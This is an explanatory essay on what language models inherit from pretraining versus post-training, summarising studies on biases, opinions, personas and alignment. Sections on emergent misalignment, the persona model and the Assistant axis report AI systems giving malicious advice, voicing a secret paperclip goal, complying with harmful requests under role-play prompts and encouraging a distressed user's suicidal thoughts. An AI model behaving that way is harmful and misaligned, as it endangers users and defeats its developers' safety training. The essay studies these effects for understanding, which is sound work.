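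Some of that is recall, since the internet contains plenty of paraphrases and Llama 2 may only have needed to recognise the task. But Breslow and colleagues found that models can also infer made-up rules from examples, so the prompt allows some real learning, though it doesn't have room for much. A million tokens, the longest prompt that many models accept, is about as many words as a child in a talkative home hears in three weeks.

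To give a model a lasting professional skill, developers usually train its weights again, and the model again needs far more practice than a person. Patel's essay describes hundreds of experts writing examples and marking schemes for a single skill, such as turning old documents into well-formatted Word files. In reinforcement learning, the model then makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. With 1,000 tasks and 500 attempts at each, the model would make 500,000 attempts, while a student who worked through 1,000 textbook problems twice would make 2,000. On those assumptions, the model needs 250 times as much practice as the student, a far smaller gap than the one in pretraining.

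Developers have had little reason to close this gap. Frank notes that the industry has pursued better performance through scale and given sample efficiency a low priority. A company also pays for those 500,000 attempts only once, because every copy of the model then has the skill, whereas each student has to practice individually.

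## How much of a chatbot's behaviour is already in its base model?

When a chatbot refuses a request or takes a side in an argument, the habit could come from pretraining or from post-training. Biologists have a similar problem telling inherited behaviour from learned behaviour in animals, and one way to solve it is cross-fostering, which means having other parents raise the young. Deer mouse pups, for example, dug their own species' burrows even when another species reared them. To run the same test on language models, researchers take two base models that turned into noticeably different chatbots, give each one the other's post-training, and check whether each new chatbot behaves more like the original with the same base model or the original with the same post-training.

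### Swapping the post-training

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran this test on cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists find in people. They chose OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and T5-11B, an older Google model, because the training data and recipes for both are public. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's developers had fine-tuned it on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks written as single questions with answers. Itzhak's group trained each base model on each collection three times, which produced 12 models. Between the three runs they changed only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples.

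The study measured 32 biases by asking questions in two versions. To test for anchoring, one version asks the model what share of some resource to allocate, and the other first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. If the arbitrary number raises the model's answers, the score is positive, up to a maximum of 1. A score near zero means no consistent bias, and a negative score means the answers shift in the opposite direction.

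Each model then has a list of 32 scores, and models that share whatever causes the biases should have the most similar lists. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models in several ways and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. The score is close to 1 if every model is much nearer to its own group than to the other, and close to 0 if the groups overlap.

| How the models are grouped | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per test scenario |
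|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By post-training data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By an algorithm that knows only the scores | 0.104 | 0.052 |

The base model mattered more than the post-training data. When the algorithm grouped the models by their scenario scores, the groups matched the base models with only two exceptions. But all of these numbers are low, so the two families overlap a good deal, and some biases changed considerably from one random seed to another. The pattern reappeared in other developers' chatbots, which were built from Llama 2 and Mistral using either Tulu-2 or another dataset, ShareGPT.

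The mice belonged to closely related species, whereas OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the text or the network's design was responsible.

The base models also showed little sign of the biases they passed on. Belief bias, for instance, means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by whether it follows. On valid arguments, T5's score went from −0.03 before fine-tuning to 0.50 afterwards, while OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most OLMo-based models still had negative scores and most T5-based models positive ones. Itzhak's group suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. A simpler possibility is that base models often fail to answer the question, which would give a score near zero whatever their tendencies. Either way,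 testing a base model directly could miss some of the tendencies that its fine-tuned versions will inherit.

### A thousand examples, or three

Many researchers think post-training mostly selects from behaviour that a base model already has. A base model can continue a text in the manner of a textbook, a sarcastic forum user or a patient expert. On this view, post-training makes the patient expert the default and adds little else. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, claiming that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use when responding to users.

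If a base model already has most of a chatbot's abilities, a small number of examples should be enough to turn it into one. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about as much text as five or six novels, without reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer sites and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%.

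LIMA could hold a conversation over several turns even though none of its 1,000 training examples was a multi-turn conversation, so it must already have learned from pretraining how conversations go. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set made it much better at this. It refused harmful requests less reliably. The training set had 13 examples of how to handle them, and LIMA responded safely to only six of ten test prompts with malicious intent.

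In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) prompted base models without changing their weights. Their method, URIAL, puts a few rules and three example answers in the style of a helpful assistant before each question. On their own set of 1,000 instructions, base models prompted this way matched or beat some of the chatbots that developers had made from the same base models.

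"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared Llama 2's chatbot with its base model token by token. The chatbot wrote an answer, and the base model then predicted each token of it from the text before. The base model's first choice was the chatbot's token 77.7% of the time, and the chatbot's token was among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while the two models usually agreed on the tokens that stated facts.

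This comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model only continued text the chatbot had begun. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three. If one of them is an opening "sorry", the base model will complete a refusal it might never have begun on its own.

### Where examples run out

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the three-example prompt on MT-Bench, a standard benchmark that scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up.

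| | Base model with the prompt: first answer, follow-up | Developer's own chatbot: first answer, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 7.61, 6.61 | 7.37, 7.03 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 7.71, 5.09 | 8.96, 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96, 5.04 | 8.96, 9.03 |

The prompt kept up with Llama 2's post-training but fell well behind Llama 3's and GPT-4's, especially on the follow-up question. Part of that gap came from the prompt, which contained no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added some two-turn examples, a smaller Llama model's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.71, still below the chatbot version's 7.73. Adding more single-turn examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. They also found that base models did fairly well with no examples at all if the program always picked the most probable token and discouraged repetition. One reason might be that web text already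 contains chatbot answers.

A chatbot's good style can also hide poor answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. On GSM8K, a test of school maths word problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy got 46.5%. Yet when they asked GPT-4o which of two answers was better, it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%. Evaluations like LIMA's, which rely on a judge's preferences, can therefore miss a large difference in ability. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

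Its defenders can reply that the maths examples also brought out an ability that was already there. To settle this, someone has to say how much teaching counts as bringing out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring it in bits:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

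Here $P_\theta$ is a program that can use a model with weights $\theta$, and $C$ is the length of the shortest such program that scores at least $\delta$ on task $T$. The program might contain a prompt, training examples or adjustments to the weights, all of which count towards its length. If a hard task needs only a short program once the model is available, most of the information the task requires must already have been in the model. Nobody can calculate the shortest program, so the figures come from a search for short ones and are upper limits on $C$.

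Without help, the three base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a paragraph, raised the score of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. If each weight takes 16 bits, the program is about a hundred-millionth the size of the model. Such a small addition can't contain school arithmetic, so the base model must already have learned most of it.

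The last few points require longer programs. A program of 151 kilobytes brought the same model to 78.4%, and longer ones gave no substantial improvement. The base model of Olmo 3, which has 7 billion weights, needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its best result of 67.6%. The base model of SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best result. Post-training greatly shortened the program needed for strong performance, and the finished chatbots did about as well as they could with only about a kilobyte.

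Post-training also raised the best maths score SmolLM3 could reach, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data of these models included the material they used to train for this test, so part of the gain may come from practice on very similar problems. Still, even programs as large as the model itself had not closed that 24-point gap when applied to the base model. Pretraining supplied most of the skill, but post-training seems to have added to it.

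### Opinions are easier to change than habits

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that the first step of post-training has a large influence on a chatbot's opinions, although the swapping experiment might suggest that these also come from its base model. They took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, from an existing collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, rephrasing some prompts as questions. They had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. They fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, on either of two common datasets, and repeated the test throughout training.

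One collection, WildChat, consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its relevant answers were neutral. The other, Alpaca, is synthetic, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. The models shifted towards the stance most common in their training collection. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca left the probability of a neutral answer almost unchanged and raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both collections were meant to teach models to follow instructions, and the change in opinions was unintended.

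Preference tuning, the next step, usually changed opinions much less, though on climate change one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27, a larger shift than Alpaca had caused on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the usually small changes to the data, since the better and worse answers in popular collections differ mostly in style and seldom in opinion. They then made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO, which trains directly on the pairs, shifted opinions a good deal with this new data, but only part of the way when the preferred side was one the model rarely took. PPO, a method of the kind used for InstructGPT, hardly changed them, because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point.

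Itzhak's group found that the base model matters most, while Bhatia's found that fine-tuning does. Both can be right, because Itzhak's group measured biases such as anchoring and Bhatia's measured stated opinions. Assistant conversations used for fine-tuning contain answers about immigration that a model can copy, but they don't teach anchoring, so a model trained on them keeps whatever tendency to anchor it already had. Bhatia's group also deliberately left out how pretraining shapes opinions. Because their test covered only stated opinions, it wouldn't reveal whether a chatbot that has learned to give neutral answers about immigration could still favour one side when it summarises a news story.

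### Drifting back

Inherited behaviour might also return after post-training has covered it up. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that it does. They describe language models as elastic, like a spring that goes back towards its original length.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a base model and saved three snapshots along the way. They then trained earlier snapshots to imitate later ones, and later snapshots to imitate earlier ones. Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three base models and three data sets. The gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 backwards, 0.1721 forwards) to a forward loss about 42% higher (0.2268 backwards, 0.3229 forwards). This may not mean that pretraining was pulling the model back, because the later snapshots had already passed through the earlier states, and that alone could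 make those states easier to return to.

In the other experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but during the second round of training their behaviour worsened faster, and then more slowly. The decline was steeper in larger models (they compared versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights). It was also steeper in a small Llama-style model after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion.

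Ji and colleagues explain this with the sizes of the data sets. When a little further training disturbs a model, they argue, the change in how well it fits each earlier data set is inversely proportional to that data set's size:

$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\times\Delta_{\text{pre}}\approx|D_{\text{post}}|\times\Delta_{\text{post}}$$

Olmo 3's pretraining used about 1,400 times as much text as its supervised fine-tuning, assuming 2,000 tokens per example. By this rule, a small disturbance would damage what the model learned from fine-tuning about 1,400 times as much as what it learned from pretraining. The proof treats the model as if it had learned from all the data together, whereas developers train on one set after another. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which the paper gives as the proof's main limitation.

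The experiment also doesn't isolate the pull of pretraining, because training on unsafe answers would make a model less safe even without that pull. A model that returned towards its base model after training on something neutral would be better evidence. Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless data weakened its safety training. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since a user who fine-tunes one for a harmless purpose may undo some of its developer's work without noticing.

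### What long reinforcement learning adds

Nearly all of these tests concern post-training in which the model learns to copy good answers or learns from ranked pairs of answers. Developers now also use long runs of reinforcement learning, such as the 21 days used for the improved Olmo 3. In one sense this is the purest form of selection, because a checker can only reward an answer that the model has already produced. Karpathy's early web agent learned almost nothing for the same reason, since it began with random key presses.

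But selection that goes on long enough can produce things that weren't there at the start. Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts:

$$0.7^{20}\approx0.0008\qquad\qquad 0.98^{20}\approx0.67$$

If training raises a model's reliability to 98% per step, it will solve about two in three 20-step problems. The base model could already produce every step, but not reliably enough to be useful on these problems. The trained model can then attempt longer problems, which it would almost never have solved before, and learn from those. Dog breeders similarly chose only among the animals they had, but eventually produced dachshunds, which look unlike any wolf.

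An experiment with a very small model is consistent with this. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes training OLMo-2-1B, which has about a billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning only had to teach the model how to lay out an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. The paper suggests that larger base models may need even less help with layout, but it didn't test any.

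Measuring selection by program length also has a weakness when it is applied to long reinforcement learning. Code that generates maths problems, checks the answers and trains the model on the results might take up only a few kilobytes but run for weeks on hundreds of processors. By that measure, the base model would already contain almost everything the run teaches. Zador's one-sentence rule for finding the best Go player has the same problem. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't include reinforcement learning among their methods, so this problem doesn't affect their results, but nobody could use their definition to show that reinforcement learning adds nothing.

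Some of what post-training adds is probably missing from the pretraining text. A web page may show a finished spreadsheet, but it seldom records the clicks, mistakes and corrections involved in making it. A model that practises the task gets feedback on all of these. So the claim that post-training only selects among behaviours the base model already has holds up well for facts and an assistant's manner, but badly for long tasks that a base model can hardly ever finish.

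Newer post-training may also remove some of what a base model inherits from human text. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with people on a large collection of psychology experiments. Newer base models behave more like the human participants than older ones do, but post-training reduces this similarity, and the reduction has grown with each generation. It is largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. For reasoning, the paper's explanation is that training for correct answers overwrites the human rules of thumb that base models pick up. The comparison doesn't separate reinforcement learning from the rest of post-training. But if the explanation is right, training a model to reason can erase the kind of inherited bias that survived when Itzhak's group swapped the instruction data.

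## What values does a model inherit from human text?

The people who wrote the pretraining text hold conflicting values, so a model can't inherit one consistent set from them. To predict their text well, it has to learn what each kind of writer is likely to write next. Evolution gives an animal a single set of drives, whereas a base model can continue a nurse's diary or a fraudster's email.

### Predicting a text means predicting its author

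Suppose that half the film reviews on a website come from fans and half from hostile critics. After "The ending was", fans write "wonderful" 40% of the time and critics 2% of the time. A model that can't tell them apart has to average the two:

$$p(\text{wonderful})=0.5\times0.40+0.5\times0.02=0.21$$

If a model gives the word "wonderful" a probability of 20% and a fan writes it, the loss is about 2.3 bits. If the model can work out from earlier sentences that the writer is a fan, it can raise the probability to 40%, and the loss falls to 1.3 bits. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that pick up clues to the author's traits, such as age, mood, job and honesty, because these help predict the next word.

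Fiction requires more, because a story has an author and characters with their own plans. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which David gives his friend Linda a lukewarm reference because he secretly wants the same job. A plausible ending has to fit what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Researchers use the term "persona" for a character that a model can produce in this way, with its own traits and manner.

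Janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment, developed this idea into the simulator account in 2022. As Astral Codex Ten explains, alignment researchers had spent the 2010s debating whether to build agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions, and janus argued that models like GPT are none of these. On the simulator account, a base model is more like the laws of physics, which govern a burglar's actions without sharing the burglar's aims. One set of weights can likewise continue both a villain's lines and a detective's. The training loss depends only on predictive accuracy, so a persona can have any aims and can be less capable than the model. For example, a model that predicts chess games well has to reproduce beginners' mistakes.

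If this is right, the training text affects which personas a base model makes likely in a given context, but it makes little sense to ask what the model itself wants.

### From many personas to one

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic extend this account to chatbots with their persona selection model. They propose that post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, and that a chatbot's behaviour mostly follows from that persona's traits. Some of their evidence comes from odd lapses by Claude models. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. In a third case, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model then wrote that the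 goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training taught Claude this goal, and pretraining text contains many such stories.

Anthropic claims that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. Amodei writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining. He is arguing against the claim that an AI trained to achieve many different goals will inevitably learn to seek power because power helps with all of them. That claim depends on a model pursuing one goal single-mindedly, and he thinks Anthropic's research shows that models are psychologically messier. But he also worries that a model might learn from science fiction to expect AIs to rebel,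 or acquire a persona that simply enjoys power.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour personas explain. At one extreme, the network only runs a simulation, and every goal belongs to a character in it. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask. They argue by analogy with evolution that post-training will mostly reuse personas. Evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes in different vertebrates instead of inventing a new limb each time, and adapting what is already there should also be easier for gradient descent. But networks with random starting weights have learned to play Go better than any person through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require personas, and longer reinforcement learning could make the persona account less accurate. Marks and colleagues didn't notice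 this happening in 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training, but they didn't measure it.

### Whose opinions and whose morals?

One way to measure a base model's opinions is to give it opinion poll questions and record the probability it assigns to each answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) did this with polls of the American public and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The typical gap between a model and a group was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes, moderate politics, and a Protestant or Catholic background. Models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups the models represented worst.

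Those figures might partly reflect how models handle multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models questions from a US Census Bureau survey (*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, 2023). The order and labels of the options had a large effect, and many models favoured the answer labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel this out, the answers were close to random. A model that answers at random will appear to agree most with whichever group is most evenly divided. So the finding that base models resemble lower-income moderates may be weak evidence about the text they learned from.

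Base models give much more informative answers when the prompt describes a person. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) wrote short first-person backstories for GPT-3 based on real participants in American election surveys, with details such as age, race and political leaning. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how that person had voted, and usually matched the participant's actual vote. Some of these votes are easy to predict, because a conservative American is very likely to vote Republican. Santurkar's group found that asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group only modestly improved its match with that group's opinions. Still, the simulator account predicts the contrast with the shuffled survey. Pretraining teaches a model which opinions go with which kinds of people, and when a prompt leaves the speaker unspecified, there may be no stable opinion to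 find.

Moral judgements look more consistent, at least where people agree. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases of What Is Right and Wrong to Do* (Schramowski et al., 2022) found that when BERT, an early language model, represents questions about whether one should do something, a direction in its internal activity separates actions people approve of from those they condemn. This direction reflects the context as well as the verb, so killing time falls on a different side from killing people. But *Knowledge of Cultural Moral Norms in Large Language Models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) found that English-language models predicted moral attitudes in surveys from dozens of countries, on topics such as divorce and homosexuality, less well than they predicted English moral norms. Fine-tuning models on the survey data improved predictions for other countries but worsened those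 for English norms.

Models also inherit human prejudices and errors of reasoning. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases*, studied a simpler system that learns only which words appear near each other in web text. It associated flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, as people do. It also associated names typical of white Americans with pleasant words and names typical of Black Americans with unpleasant ones. Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Show Human-like Content Effects on Reasoning*, found that large base models share people's belief bias, which was almost absent from the two much smaller base models that Itzhak's group tested.

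The association between names and pleasantness can build up from millions of news reports and stories, each unremarkable by itself, without any author stating a prejudice. A model probably learns much else about what people value in the same way.

### One bad habit brings others

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can bring out a whole character in a model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

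*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, reproduced the effect with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that the new training did more than wear away the model's safety training. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests also gave broadly malicious answers, but only after it was trained on bad advice. They got the same result with reinforcement learning, which gives the model a single score per answer and so could hardly teach it how to be malicious across many subjects. The reasoning models they trained this way sometimes wrote, while working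 out an answer, that they were taking on a "bad boy" persona.

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by asking what sort of character would give such an answer. The insecure code is evidence about the Assistant, and gradient descent shifts the weights towards characters who would write it. An illustration shows how quickly the evidence could add up. If a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a helpful one to write each insecure answer, then

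$$\text{odds after }n\text{ examples}=\text{odds before}\times 2^{n}$$

Starting odds of a million to one against malice would become even after 20 examples, and the training set had 6,000. Real networks don't update this cleanly, and several other characters, such as a sarcastic one, would also fit the evidence. But the explanation makes a prediction that has held up. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code in each training example, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned, even though the training data is nearly the same.

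Wang and colleagues also looked inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, each of which tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data and looked for features that became more active after the fine-tuning on bad advice. Of 2.1 million features, the one that most strongly controlled the misalignment was one they called a toxic persona. Marks and colleagues add that in pretraining documents it is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. In a model trained on insecure code, about 200 examples of good behaviour reversed the misalignment completely. This is easier to explain if the model had switched characters than if it had learned malice from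 scratch.

### Where the villain comes from

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace these features to particular kinds of web page. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, after which the models gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 17% to 35% of the time. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions became more active, and features for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. In one model, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more often than fine-tuning on the bad advice had. Strengthening features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never produced misaligned answers.

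The companies don't publish these models' pretraining data, so Vetter's group searched a million documents from an open collection for the text that most activated the harmful features. They found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning models on those pages didn't reliably make them misaligned, but training them on the same content did after a language model rewrote it as requests and answers.

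This fits the persona account quite well. A story about a tyrant teaches a model more about tyrants but gives no evidence that the Assistant is one, whereas a tyrannical answer to a user's question does. Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the format or the machine-written wording mattered more. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's answers from a chemistry question site, using the most upvoted answer to each question for one set and the most downvoted for the other. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, so machine-written wording isn't necessary to cause it. But the upvoted answers caused some too, which a persona can't easily explain. Some of the effect probably occurs because further training of any kind weakens what post-training added.

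A chatbot with emergent misalignment resembles its base model only a little. If the misalignment simply uncovered the base model, both would tend to give bad answers to the same questions. Zhang and colleagues scored both models' answers to 1,414 everyday questions for harmlessness and found an average correlation of 0.30, which means that the base model's scores accounted for about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's. The average scores also usually differed. The fine-tuning data therefore seems to matter a good deal in determining which inherited character appears.

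### What the Assistant is built from

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared the Assistant with a model's other personas. They had three chatbots play 275 characters, ranging from an editor to a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the network's internal activity for each character, treated the averages as points in a space, and found the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, fantastical or bohemian characters such as bards lay towards one end of that direction, and evaluators, analysts and consultants towards the other. The Assistant, the chatbot's ordinary persona, lay very close to the analysts' end, but nearer the middle along the other main directions. The Assistant axis is the line from the average character to the Assistant.

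To test whether the axis exists before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the chatbot versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and applied it to the corresponding base models. They gave each base model an opening such as "My job is to", shifted its internal activity towards the Assistant end, and collected 400 continuations at each strength. The shift produced more speakers who were therapists, consultants or other helpful professionals, and fewer with a religious calling. When the opening was "I would describe myself as", the speakers became friendlier and kinder. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant comes mostly from helpful human characters learned in pretraining, and that post-training adds other traits, such as being an AI.

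The experiment shows that the direction already has a meaning in the base model. It doesn't show that the base model contained a ready-made Assistant, because the researchers found the direction in the finished chatbots and used another language model to sort the continuations into categories. A base model also has to represent many personas that no company would want as its assistant.

Post-training doesn't remove the other characters a model learned from human text. When Lu and colleagues asked the three chatbots harmful questions directly, the chatbots gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When the prompt first assigned a character likely to comply, such as an extremist, the rate rose to between 65% and 89%. Even without such a prompt, the chatbots moved away from the Assistant end of the axis when a simulated user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own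 nature, though they stayed near it during conversations about coding and writing. Keeping their internal activity from falling below its usual level on the axis cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering their scores on tests of ability.

One paragraph of text can move a chatbot a long way from the character its developers trained. Nothing similar happens to an animal's instincts. A frightened deer mouse may behave unusually, but it can't take on the instincts of a fox.

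### Hunger, fear, attachment and guilt

Evolution gave people drives that affect their behavior whether or not anyone puts them into words. A model learns about those drives from what people have written. It might acquire a description of a drive, which lets it write accurately about the drive or produce a character who has it. It might also acquire a disposition, which changes what the model does even when nobody has mentioned the drive.

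A model inherits only descriptions of hunger from human text. The answer about sugar includes a correct explanation of the craving and even a claim to share it, but the model has no blood sugar and no internal signal that gets stronger until it eats. The training loss doesn't depend on whether the model is fed. The model lacks thirst and pain for the same reason, since they also depend on a body's condition.

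It is less clear whether a model inherits fear. In animals, fear begins with circuits such as the one that makes a mouse run from a bird, and it helps them survive. A language model has no such circuit, but it has learned from stories and forum posts how people in trouble think and write. Marks and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced panicked text while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse when it did. The model was doing more than describing panic, because nobody had asked for the panicked text and it seemed to affect what the model did next. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so once the text contains a panicked sentence, a fitting continuation is what a panicked person would do. The result is something like a disposition, but it doesn't serve the purpose that fear serves in an animal.

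Attachment depends on a particular individual. A baby becomes attached to the people who look after it, and the bond lasts for years and changes how both sides behave. A model can learn the language of affection from text, but its weights are the same for every user, and anything it learns about one person is lost with the prompt unless someone saves it. A model can also sound affectionate without the care that attachment normally brings. In one of Lu's simulated conversations with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 drifted away from the Assistant persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

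Guilt, indignation and a sense of fairness have the best chance of becoming dispositions, because people act on them largely through language. They apologise, accuse each other and argue about who deserves what, so the text records both the feeling and the behaviour that goes with it. But pretraining alone doesn't seem to turn them into stable preferences. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice puzzle and a program for poisoning a city's water, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message by predicting how the coin had landed. It predicted the side that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time, even though it wasn't writing the Assistant's lines. Across 50 versions of this test, its base model typically gave both sides about the same probability. The base model could surely write a character who refuses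 to poison anyone, but it took post-training for that aversion to affect predictions when no character had expressed it.

Emergent misalignment, in which training a model to have one bad trait brings out others, suggests that models learn from pretraining which moral traits go together. Text contains few people who sabotage their customers but are otherwise kind, so a model learns to associate sabotage with other bad traits. If good traits are linked in the same way, training a model to be honest about code may also make it somewhat more honest about other things. Hunger, which evolution gave humans, has no similar link to moral traits, because people of any character can be hungry.

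## Can developers choose what a model inherits?

Developers decide what goes into a model's pretraining text, whereas nobody chose the environments in which our ancestors evolved. Developers' control is incomplete, because nobody can read trillions of tokens, and unwanted text gets in, including pages that chatbots wrote. But software can score every document, and developers can act on the scores. For example, if the text includes a web page on how to cheat pensioners out of their savings, developers can delete the page, have a language model rewrite it as a warning, or keep it with a label that marks it as harmful. They can also leave the page unchanged and add documents that show the conduct they want.

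### Labelling good and bad text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared labelling text, deleting unwanted text and ordinary pretraining, using small networks of 124 million weights trained on 3.3 billion tokens. In one task, which aimed to avoid offensive text, a classifier scored every sentence and the researchers put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The network learned to predict the markers along with the text. To get inoffensive text, the researchers started its output with the good marker.

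An ordinary model learns to write offensive sentences about as often as they appear in its training text. Suppose that 2% of sentences are offensive and the classifier catches nine in ten of them. The offensive share of the sentences marked good is then

$$\frac{0.02\times0.1}{0.98+0.02\times0.1}\approx0.002$$

A model that predicts accurately after the good marker will therefore write offensive sentences about 0.2% of the time. It can still learn facts and grammar from the bad sentences, which it couldn't do if developers had deleted them.

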